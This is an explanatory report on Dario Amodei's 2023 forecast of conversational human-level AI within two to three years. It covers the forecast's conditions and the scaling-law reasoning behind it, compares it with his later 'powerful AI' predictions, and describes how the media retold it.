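# Dario Amodei's August 2023 forecast of human-level AI in two to three years

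## What Amodei said in August 2023, and with what conditions

In August 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, estimated that in two or three years there could be an AI model that seems like a generally well-educated person during an hour or so of conversation. He said this in a two-hour interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), released on 8 August. Counting from that date, the forecast window ran from August 2025 to August 2026.

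The words "human level" came from the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel. Amodei's estimate of two to three years applied only to one level of ability, which this report calls the conversation threshold. He distinguished it from several other levels, for which he gave no precise dates.

### Amodei, Anthropic and the models of mid-2023

Amodei was a physicist before he worked on AI. He worked on speech recognition at a lab at the Chinese company Baidu, then on the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He left OpenAI in 2020 to co-found Anthropic. Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023, according to the Fortune article *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023). It is a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, and it builds advanced models partly to study how to make them safe.

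Anthropic had already written in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) that AI might equal or exceed human performance at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It thought this broad picture more likely than not, but added that its own work on AI might have biased it. The same caution applies to Amodei, who knew what the laboratories were planning to build but also ran a company whose value depended on those plans succeeding.

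A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can converse, write and solve problems. Anthropic had released its newest model, Claude 2, on 11 July 2023. The launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), reports that the model scored 76.5% on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam and 88.0% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On the GRE, a test for applicants to American graduate schools, it scored above the 90th percentile in reading and writing and near the median in quantitative reasoning. It could take in hundreds of pages at once.

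Claude 2's results already looked like those of an educated person. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel told Amodei that in 2018 he would have taken such results for human-level intelligence, but the model plainly fell short of it. Amodei said the gap had surprised him too. He said the range of human ability had turned out to be wide, and models were entering it at different points for different tasks. They might already be close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, but they were only starting to prove simple theorems. They also made "really dumb mistakes" and were poor at correcting themselves or carrying out a long task.

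Patel then asked what salary Claude would earn as an Anthropic employee. Amodei compared it to an intern in most areas, but said it might be better than anyone at the company in a few. He found the comparison hard to make because chatbots were designed to answer one question or a few and had no long life of experience to draw on. Holding an hour's conversation on equal terms therefore required more than the ability to score well on exams.

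### The question and the reply

The exchange begins almost 28 minutes into the interview. Patel and Amodei had been discussing whether AI systems would speed up AI research and so improve faster themselves. Patel then asked when, given all this, Amodei expected "something kind of human level".

Amodei said the timing of human-level AI "depends on the thresholds". One threshold was that someone who looks at a model and talks to it for an hour or so finds that "it's basically like a generally well educated human". He said that might not be very far away, and added, "I think that could happen in two or three years." He based this on the industry's capacity to keep building larger models. A minute later he described the same level as a model that "kind of sounds like a reasonably generally educated human across the board", and said it could be quite close.

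Amodei's standard is an educated generalist, well below an expert in any field. He named no test, judges or pass mark. He also did not say whether the person talking to the model is a casual user or a specialist who spends the hour looking for weaknesses, and a model might satisfy a casual user years before it satisfies a specialist. "Sounds like" limits the claim to conversation, while "across the board" makes the standard stricter by excluding a model that talks well on only some subjects.

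Amodei also said only that AI "could" reach this level in two or three years. Taken literally, that would be true even if it never did. In context he meant more than bare possibility, since he thought the level was near and named only one main obstacle. But he did not say that AI would reach it, or how likely that was. Patel dropped the "could" during the same interview. He soon asked what things would look like "after we get to this point in two to three years", and later spoke of models "getting to human level in some things" over the same period. Amodei answered the questions without correcting the paraphrases.

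### The levels he did not date

Straight after the estimate, Amodei listed what a model at the conversation threshold might still be unable to do:

- It might not be existentially dangerous, that is, a threat to humanity as a whole. He suspected that it would not quite be.
- It might not be able to take over most AI research.
- It might not seriously change how the economy works.

Things got "a little murky after that", he said, and these levels might come "at various times after that".

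A few minutes earlier he had sounded more definite. Patel had asked whether models would surpass people in some areas and lag in others, and Amodei replied that it depended on the concern. He mentioned a disaster caused by models with the wrong goals, people misusing models to make weapons of mass destruction, AI taking over research from humans, and AI becoming as economically productive as an average person. He said the answers differed for each, "although I suspect they will all come within a few years".

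The two remarks are compatible. If the conversation threshold came in 2025 or 2026 and the rest followed over the next year or two, everything would have come within a few years of 2023. The remarks differ in confidence. In the earlier one he suspected a short span for everything, while in the later one he gave an order but no length of time. Neither supports a claim that Amodei predicted AI would be able to do most research or transform the economy in 2025 or 2026. But the earlier remark shows that he didn't expect a long gap, so it would be equally wrong to read him as putting those things decades away.

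### A slowdown for safety

Amodei thought a decision to slow down for safety was the thing most likely to keep the model from arriving on time. A single company or the whole industry might choose to slow down, or government might impose restrictions that slowed progress. Based on "the logistical and economic ability to scale" alone, he said, the world was not far from the conversation threshold. Later in the interview he added that he was describing what the economy would do if left to itself, and was not saying it should.

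Amodei was asking Congress for measures of this kind at the time. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, submitted to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July, Amodei (2023) recommended that new models have to pass safety tests during development and before release. He acknowledged "a real possibility" that rigorous standards would cause a substantial slowdown, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome", though he hoped companies would instead compete to meet the standards. Anthropic had also said in March that it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. When Patel asked how the company would keep up once a single training run cost $10 billion, Amodei replied that progress at that scale might bring serious danger, and with it decisions "not to scale as fast as we could, which we support".

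The 2023 estimate is conditional. The absence of human-level AI in August 2026 would have been little evidence about Amodei's judgement of the technology if governments or companies had held development back, but it would have counted against him if they had continued and the models had stalled.

### Why such a model might not replace workers

Patel found it odd that a model could pass a Turing test for an educated person and still not contribute to the economy or substitute for people in it, and he asked why. The term "Turing test" was Patel's, and the test is stricter than anything Amodei had described, because a judge converses by text and actively tries to tell the machine from a person.

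Amodei's first answer concerned skill level. A worker who beats the average person at every task may add little where the people already doing the job are far above average. His example was AI research, where he needed something strong enough to speed up "the thousand experts who are best at it". He called this a matter of comparative advantage, an economist's term for what someone does relatively best, but he was making the simpler point that a laboratory full of leading specialists gains little from one more generally educated colleague.

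He then discussed what he called "mysterious frictions". A company with a chatbot that could in principle do everything its customer-service system does must still work out where to fit it in, how staff will use it and what the workflow should be. A chatbot that appears to do a task is a long way from a system that 100,000 people are using. He said many customers in 2023 were getting much less out of the models than they could have, because working these things out takes time. In Patel's second interview, *Dario Amodei*, in February 2026, he made much the same argument using the term diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and the economy.

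The argument from expert skill explains the delay in research well, but it explains a delay in the wider economy less well, because much paid office work requires only a competent generalist. For that work, Amodei's case depends almost entirely on friction. He could also have argued here that talking well for an hour is different from completing a job over days, since he had already said that models lost track on extended tasks. He expected reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, to fix that without much extra computing power.

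None of this changed Amodei's "basic picture", in which models would help build better models and speed up human work until they eventually did most of it. He distrusted any precise curve for this process and expected it to be "a mess", but fast. He called his own record on commercial questions "terrible" and said he knew of nobody whose record was great. He put the AI revenue of several companies at between $100 million and $1 billion a year, and would not guess whether revenues would reach $100 billion before the technology had advanced again.

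### The separate claim about biological weapons

Amodei also used the phrase "two to three years" in his Senate testimony that summer, for a different claim that is easily confused with this one. He described the risks of AI by when they would arise. He said bias and misinformation were already present. Misuse of models that had become much better at science and engineering, above all in biology, was two to three years away. Systems that act on their own and escape control were a long-term risk.

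The evidence came from a six-month Anthropic study. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing a model for harmful knowledge. The model lacked the safeguards on its public version. Amodei told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon required specialised expertise not found on Google or in textbooks. He said current models could supply some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them unless developers put safeguards in place.

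In one respect this is harder for a model than meeting the conversation threshold, since few well-educated people could help with such a project. The shared date is less strange given Amodei's view that models' abilities are uneven. He told Patel that discovery in biology depends heavily on broad knowledge, and that models already had more knowledge than people but lacked the skill to put it together. A model could become dangerous in biology while still being poor at conversation, or the reverse.

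Even at the hearing, it was easy to confuse the dates for different risks. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away" and gave biological dangers as his illustration. Amodei separated the two, saying that the biological risks were likely in two to three years and that those from truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not a whole lot longer. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who testified beside him, gave a much wider range for human-level intelligence, from a few years to a few decades.

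When Patel raised the biological claim in the interview, Amodei repeated that, on the present trend, two or three years would bring "a real problem". Patel objected that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 as too risky to release, which looked laughable in hindsight. Amodei answered that the evidence was now far stronger but still uncertain. He said the risk of being "there" in two or three years was substantial but not certain, and that it "could be 50-50".

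That figure is about danger and is not a probability for the human-level estimate. Amodei gave it about a quarter of an hour after that estimate, in reply to a question about exaggerated fears of misuse, and moments earlier in the same answer he spoke of a risk that "we don't want to take". The "10% or 20%" that Oreskovic had reported in July was Amodei's guess at the chance that AI as a whole would go wrong, so it doesn't apply to the estimate either. He gave no probability for the conversation threshold. When Patel later asked him to put probabilities on how hard it would be to make AI safe, he said he was "not super into" questions of that kind.

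## Why he expected it: the argument from scale

Amodei based the 2023 estimate on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that enlarging simple learning systems and giving them enough data is sufficient for general intelligence. He came to this view between 2014 and 2017 by running experiments, and he had no theory to explain why scaling worked. He told Patel in 2023 that it was "almost entirely an empirical fact".

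### From speech recognition to the Big Blob of Compute

In 2014 Amodei joined a group at Baidu led by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. His task was to build the best speech recogniser he could, and the group had plenty of data and graphics chips. He tried the simplest changes, which were adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it new data. The results improved in very consistent patterns. He didn't know that this was unusual, and at first he assumed the pattern held only for speech.

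Shortly before OpenAI started, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general, and that a researcher's job was mostly to clear obstacles. Over the next few years he saw the same thing in systems that played the video game Dota and in robotics. He thought robotics was only short of data, though many people considered it a counterexample.

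There was plenty of text to train on, and predicting it well requires other skills. Amodei's example was a story in which Mary puts an object in a room and Chuck removes it while she isn't looking. To predict what Mary thinks, a model has to keep track of what she doesn't know. GPT-1, a language model that Alec Radford built at OpenAI, convinced him. With a little extra training it could also do quite different language tasks, and Amodei concluded that a good language model was "sort of halfway to everywhere".

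He wrote the general idea down in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its message, as he put it to Patel in February 2026, is that clever new techniques matter very little and only a few things matter much. He remembered listing seven. The versions he gave from memory in the two interviews differ:

| Factor | August 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Named | Not named |
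| Computing power | Named | Named |
| Quantity of data | Named | Named |
| Quality of data | Named | Named, with a broad range of data |
| Length of training | Not named | Named |
| Loss function, or objective | Named | Named; it must keep working at any scale |
| Symmetries (a network design suited to the structure of the data) | Named | Not named |
| Conditioning (keeping the arithmetic stable) | Named | Named with normalisation, as the last two factors |
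| A factor he had forgotten | One | None |

In 2023 he also called the first group "the key four", though he named five. Most of the differences are minor. Swapping model size for length of training changes little, because the computing power used in a training run depends on both the size of the model and how much text it processes. The omission of symmetries in 2026 matters more, because he had included the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, under that heading. Earlier designs could not easily use text from far back, and he thought the transformer removed that obstacle.

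The date of the document is uncertain too. In 2023 Amodei could not remember whether he wrote it before or after the transformer paper came out in June 2017. In 2026 he dated his hypothesis to 2017 but said GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so he may have been thinking of Radford's work inside the company. He said in 2023 that he should probably publish the document for historical reasons, but no public copy seems to have appeared since. Its predictions are therefore known only from Amodei's recollections, which he gave after scaling had succeeded.

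Others publicly expressed similar views. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay responding to GPT-3's release in 2020, describes neural networks as absorbing data and computing power and showing new abilities as they grow. Its author was surprised that GPT-3's much larger size had not brought diminishing returns.

### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws concern loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do this for each piece of text in the test set, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 50% would have a loss of about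 0.69.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, Amodei among them, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss followed a power law in the computing power used for training:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power, C₀ is a constant fitted to the data and α is about 0.05. The law applies when developers divide the computing power sensibly between a larger model and more text.

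If a developer uses a hundred times as much computing power, the constant cancels out and the new loss is 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, times the old one, a reduction of about a fifth. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the computing power. The improvements are small but regular, and Amodei said that researchers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures.

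His tentative explanation to Patel was that language has a few very common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones, and that each tenfold increase in scale captures more of the tail. He added that this didn't explain why the improvement was so smooth.

### Where "two or three years" came from

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but Amodei's forecast was about conversation. He acknowledged this gap, saying that the average was "super predictable" but that specific abilities were very hard to predict and sometimes arrived abruptly. He compared this to the difference between forecasting the climate and forecasting the weather on one particular day. There were some early signs, such as a model's probability of giving the right answer to a sum, which might climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model answered correctly.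 But there was no formula for calculating the loss at which a model could hold an hour of educated conversation, and so no way to calculate the date from the law.

Amodei based the date on his judgement of two trends, one of which was the models' growing ability. He said that the 2023 models had begun to make progress in mathematics and programming, where the 2022 models had been weak, and that he no longer saw any area where they weren't improving. They didn't seem "terribly far" from human ability to him.

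The other factor was money, which he thought was driving most of the acceleration. He expected spending on the largest models to rise by a factor of about 100, while chips got faster and algorithms improved. He gave neither a starting figure nor a date. If spending started at roughly $100 million, about what OpenAI had indicated GPT-4 cost, a hundredfold rise would mean training runs of about $10 billion. He also expected networks of data centres to cost as much as aircraft carriers.

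Under the 2020 scaling law, a hundredfold rise in spending would by itself cut the loss by a fifth, and better chips and algorithms would cut it further. Whether that would be enough to reach the conversation threshold was a matter of opinion. Amodei conceded that the curves were "starting to bend", meaning that loss was falling less than a straight extrapolation implied. But he suspected that the last small improvements might matter most, perhaps making the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by another physicist. He also noted that scores on practical tests were still rising steadily.

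The scaling hypothesis doesn't include a timeline. It could be true and models could still take until 2040 to reach the conversation threshold if spending grew slowly. Evidence for the hypothesis therefore supports the 2023 estimate only when combined with the spending forecast and Amodei's sense of how much the models still had to improve.

### How he thought it could fail

Patel asked how Amodei would explain it if progress stopped short of human level. Amodei distinguished a flaw in the theory from two practical problems, running out of data or computing power. He did not expect either shortage, and said there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more.

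He thought a flaw in the theory was very unlikely. The network design might be wrong, although the transformer had removed the obvious weakness. Otherwise, he would suspect next-word prediction. To program at a very high level, a model must get a few rare pieces of text exactly right. Training on every word alike might reward it mostly for getting the surface of the text right, and too little for getting those rare pieces right. If developers trained a much bigger model in 2024 and it was no better, he said, "that's the explanation I would reach for". He would then turn to some form of reinforcement learning (RL), which he said would be slower because people have to design the reward, whereas the next word is always there to predict.

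### Slower pre-training and the rise of reinforcement learning

By early 2025 many people thought something like this had happened. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) described growing evidence that pre-training "may be hitting a wall" and said the major companies were turning to "reasoning" models. These work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning.

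On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pre-training loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that laboratories use the measure in shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a view close to Amodei's, that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

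Most of the later improvement came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 models at METR, an independent evaluator. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reported that pre-training had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training.

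Under the 2020 law, cutting a loss of 0.90 by 0.022 in a year corresponds to about 1.6 times as much computing power, and cutting it by 0.156 corresponds to about 45 times as much. The true exponent for OpenAI's test data may be quite different, so these figures are only illustrative, but it's hard to see how more spending alone could have produced the change. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the long flat stretch reflects trouble at one company more than a limit of the method.

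The measurement may also be at fault. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, though Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubted that it was. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could hide some real improvement.

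A comparison with general ability shows what RL contributed in the meantime. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that pre-training loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. The post set loss beside Anthropic's index of general capability, and a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

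| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from RL. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

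GPT-4.5 comes closest to the test Amodei described, in which a much bigger model turns out to be no better. But it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so next-word prediction had not stopped working. RL had achieved more, with hardly any change in the loss. The industry moved to RL, the remedy Amodei had named, even though the failure he thought would make it necessary had not happened.

The move also affected the pace of progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of notes, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the best models' scores on a public capability index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Progress in Anthropic's own models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Someone extrapolating from pre-training alone in 2023 would have missed both changes.

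Amodei's guess that RL could teach models long tasks without much extra computing power has held up less well. He had told Patel that his earlier belief in heavy RL came from underestimating what models learn on their own. Yet in 2020 he had wondered whether the best path was to give a model as much RL as pre-training, and the industry later moved considerably towards that. By 2026 he was describing RL results that rise with the logarithm of training time, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the training time. Anthropic now has thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post.

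### Money and data

Neither practical limit stopped progress. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The figure covers every experiment and training run, so Anthropic cannot have spent $10 billion on a single run in those six months. If $100 million was the right starting point, the hundredfold rise in the cost of a training run had not happened at Amodei's own company by mid-2026, though total spending had grown greatly.

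The same filing showed that Anthropic also planned to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's building programme that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

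This supports Amodei's emphasis on the quality of data, and also his low opinion of clever model designs. Patel and Han think new designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, which fits his picture of removing obstacles. But much of the gain from data took ingenuity, such as training a separate program to pick out the most useful text. The experiments were also about a million times smaller than GPT-4, by the estimate Patel had quoted in 2023, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for big models. They did not test whether AI-written text can replace human text once that runs short. They have no particular reason to think it can't, but if it can't, they expect the main source of pre-training progress to stall.

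### Whether reinforcement learning confirms the hypothesis

When Patel asked in 2026 what the scaling hypothesis now was, Amodei said he had held the same one since 2017 and that it had never been only about language models. It called for an objective that could keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal. He thought reinforcement learning (RL) was repeating the history of pre-training. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet. RL had started with mathematics contests, and he expected it to generalise too as developers added coding and many other tasks.

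Patel objected that RL had no publicly known scaling law and that it wasn't clear what developers were supposed to be scaling. Amodei replied that other companies had published smooth curves for mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw the same in a wide variety of tasks. Outsiders can check the contest results but not Anthropic's. These curves are also weaker evidence than the 2020 law, because each RL task has its own score and there is no common measure like loss.

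Patel also raised an objection that he attributed, with some hesitation, to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods using more computation eventually outperform others, which Amodei regards as the same hypothesis as his own. The objection is that a person learns to use a spreadsheet or a web browser on the job, without billions of dollars' worth of data, computing and specially built practice tasks. If models need all that, they may lack the core of human learning, and companies may be scaling the wrong thing.

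Amodei accepted that models' need for so much data was a puzzle. In 2023 he had estimated that models were a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the human brain but learned from a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. In 2026 he answered that evolution has already shaped a person's brain, whereas a model starts from random numbers. He placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and human learning. He said a trained model could also learn quickly from material it was given during use. Patel asked why, in that case, companies built practice tasks for particular office programs. Amodei said Anthropic wanted the model to generalise from many examples and did not need to cover every skill.

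The reply explains why a model might need so much data, but it doesn't show that models can learn a job as people do. This matters less for the 2023 estimate, because the conversation threshold concerns how a model talks after training, and a model can talk like an educated person even if it has read thousands of times more than anyone could. The objection is much stronger against the idea that such a model could replace a worker, who has to keep learning for months.

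A hypothesis with seven factors is also difficult to refute. If a large model disappoints, a defender can blame the data, the objective or the numerical stability. If a new design succeeds, as the transformer did, the defender can say that it removed an obstacle. Amodei's two lists differ in what they include, which makes the hypothesis even harder to refute. Still, he said in 2023 that he would be "very surprised" by a wall unrelated to the network design. A series of much larger, well-built models with no gain in ability would have counted heavily against him, as would a laboratory overtaking the others with a new idea and far less computing power.

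Predicting which abilities appear at which loss would be a harder test, and nobody has passed it. When OpenAI released its figures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. In his post, Pachocki forecasts "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news, whose summary doesn't list any.

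## How it was reported and compared with his later forecasts

No established news outlet seems to have covered Amodei's estimate in August 2023. It became better known later, when people compared it with his newer forecasts. Many people who repeated it shortened it to something like "human-level AI in two to three years", leaving out the level of ability his timeline referred to.

### Retellings of the 2023 estimate

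The Marketing AI Institute, which teaches marketers about AI, covered the interview in *Brace Yourself*, which carried the headline "AI Expert Forecasts Human-Level AI in Just 2-3 Years". The headline combines the wording of Patel's question with the timeframe from Amodei's answer, and omits that his threshold was about conversation.

The article's text is more careful than its headline in saying that human-level AI "could" arrive in that time and would not quickly replace human workers. But it omits the hour of conversation, the comparison to a generally well-educated person, and the possible slowdown for safety. Without the conversation threshold, the point about workers is puzzling, since a system with general human-level intelligence ought to be able to do many jobs. The article attributes this delay to the need for further development for particular uses, whereas Amodei had stressed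 expert skill and friction.

The article also makes the forecast sound more scientific than it was. It says that AI models follow a predictable path to new capabilities and that this lets Amodei forecast human-level intelligence, but he had called only the loss predictable.

Paul Roetzer, the institute's founder, concluded that most organisations were writing policies for current AI, and that these policies would be obsolete within months. Amodei had similarly urged the Senate in July to set policy for where the technology would be in two to three years. That advice is sensible whether or not the AI of 2025 or 2026 counts as human-level.

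The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz kept more of Amodei's original statement in his notes on the interview that week, including the hour of talk and the comparison with an educated human. He wrote that the estimate might mean either that a model would be impossible to tell from a person or that it would offer intellectual conversation of similar quality. He would have been surprised by the first within two to three years, but not by the second. The second is closer to what Amodei said, because a model can be as good to talk to as an educated person and still be recognizable because it answers too fast or knows too much. Mowshowitz disagreed with Amodei on much else and didn't think the models of 2023 were within the human range at all, so his lack of surprise suggests the estimate was less radical than the headline.

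Patel also remembered the forecast as stronger than it was. When he interviewed Amodei again in February 2026, he recalled Amodei saying that we "should expect" systems that are hard to tell apart from a well-educated human over an hour. Patel kept the hour but changed "could" to an expectation, and "basically like" to something closer to a Turing test. He was judging this stronger version when he said Amodei had been right.

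### The later forecasts

From October 2024 Amodei was forecasting a much higher level of ability, which he called "powerful AI" or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He described it in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a November 2025 analysis from an AI safety organisation, quotes the main parts of the definition:

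- The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels.
- It can do anything that a person working remotely can do with a computer, and do it better than the most capable humans.
- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

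Amodei repeated versions of this forecast over the next sixteen months. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans"* quotes his remarks to the Wall Street Journal at Davos and gives his late 2024 forecast for artificial general intelligence, a term he dismisses as marketing. Effective Altruism Forum user Cody_Fenwick quotes Amodei's statement of February 2025. *The Adolescence of Technology* is Amodei's own essay from January 2026.

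| Date and occasion | Level described | Time given | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, interview with Patel | Like a generally well-educated human in an hour's talk | Two or three years (August 2025 to August 2026) | "Could happen" |
| October 2024, "Machines of Loving Grace" | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | A possibility; it might take much longer |
| November 2024, Lex Fridman's podcast | AGI | 2026 or 2027 | An extrapolation from the curves of progress |
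| January 2025, Davos | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | Perhaps 2027, perhaps later, but not "a whole bunch longer" | Unsure of the year |
| February 2025, written statement | Country of geniuses | 2026 or 2027; no later than 2030 | "Possibly" for the first, "almost certainly" for the second |
| January 2026, essay | Powerful AI | One to two years (January 2027 to January 2028) | "Could be as little as"; perhaps considerably longer |
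| February 2026, interview with Patel | Country of geniuses | One to two years, maybe one to three (February 2027 to February 2029); within ten years | A 50/50 hunch for the first, about 90% for the second |

The later rows describe roughly the same level of capability, so readers can compare their dates directly, but the 2023 row describes a lower level. The table doesn't show how likely Amodei thought powerful AI was by any particular year before 2026, because he had given only possibilities, an extrapolation and an outer limit. "As early as 2026" and "no later than 2030" are the start and end of a range.

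Even the 2026 percentages are imprecise. Amodei attributed half of the remaining 10% to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the same interview he gave the ten-year forecast as "99%, 95%".

Anthropic's own wording also varied. In AI policy recommendations sent to the White House in March 2025, the company said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but its blog post about them said that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The post attributed this expectation to "Machines of Loving Grace", which had offered 2026 only as an early possibility. Redwood Research noticed the same variation and assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. Redwood estimated the real chance at about 6%, but that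 was before progress sped up in 2026. It proposed counting the forecast as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, other remote scientific work, or most remote office jobs.

By this time established outlets were covering Amodei's forecasts, and some made them stronger than he had. A Windows Central headline said he claimed AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything, "even robotics", within three years. But in the remarks the article quotes, robotics comes "eventually", after AI reaches the level he was trying to date. The Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic CEO Makes Radical New AI Predictions* said that his 2024 essay "confidently predicts" AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner at everything, but Amodei had written "most relevant fields".

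Two reports of the January 2026 essay also differ in how certain they make Amodei sound. Fortune (2026) wrote that powerful AI "may" arrive in as little as one to two years, which is faithful to the essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief" that it would come within a year or two. In February, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quoted Amodei's "could" but left out his 50/50 odds.

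Amodei did this to his own forecasts as well. He told Patel in 2026 that in "Machines of Loving Grace" he had said "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", though he called it a hunch. In the same interview he complained that people kept misunderstanding his predictions about programming. He had said AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code, and people thought he meant companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He considered these "worlds apart", with several stages in between. The shortened version of the 2023 estimate also presents an early stage as a much later one.

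### Does the date keep receding?

Around April 2025, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called Amodei's record suspicious. According to the commenter, Amodei had said in 2023 that something that sounded a lot like AGI would arrive in two to three years, and twenty months later it was still two to three years away. The commenter compared him to Elon Musk, who had promised almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

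Cody_Fenwick, who worked at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, replied that this summary was inaccurate. He quoted the 2023 estimate and the February 2025 statement and argued that they were about different things. He added that the forecast dates overlapped substantially and that Amodei had signalled uncertainty both times. The overlap covers the first eight months of 2026.

The reply to Fenwick was that a "generally well-educated human" and the "highly intelligent people" of the 2025 statement sounded like much the same thing, and that Amodei had never explained the difference. Another comment answered that talking like a smart person is quite different from doing novel scientific research. (Fenwick certainly wrote the first reply, but it is unclear who wrote this last one.)

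The 2023 interview supports Fenwick's side, because Amodei had already distinguished the conversation threshold from the ability to take over AI research and change the economy, which powerful AI would have. He made this distinction before anyone could accuse him of missing a date, and his full description of the higher level was public about six months before the forum exchange. The phrase "highly intelligent people" is vague by itself, but the same sentence of the statement then refers to a country of geniuses.

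The commenter has a point that the levels were close together, since Amodei suspected in 2023 that they would all come "within a few years". His later forecasts of late 2026 or early 2027, between three and four years after that interview, fit the remark. They add a date for something he had left open in 2023, and don't push back the date he had already given.

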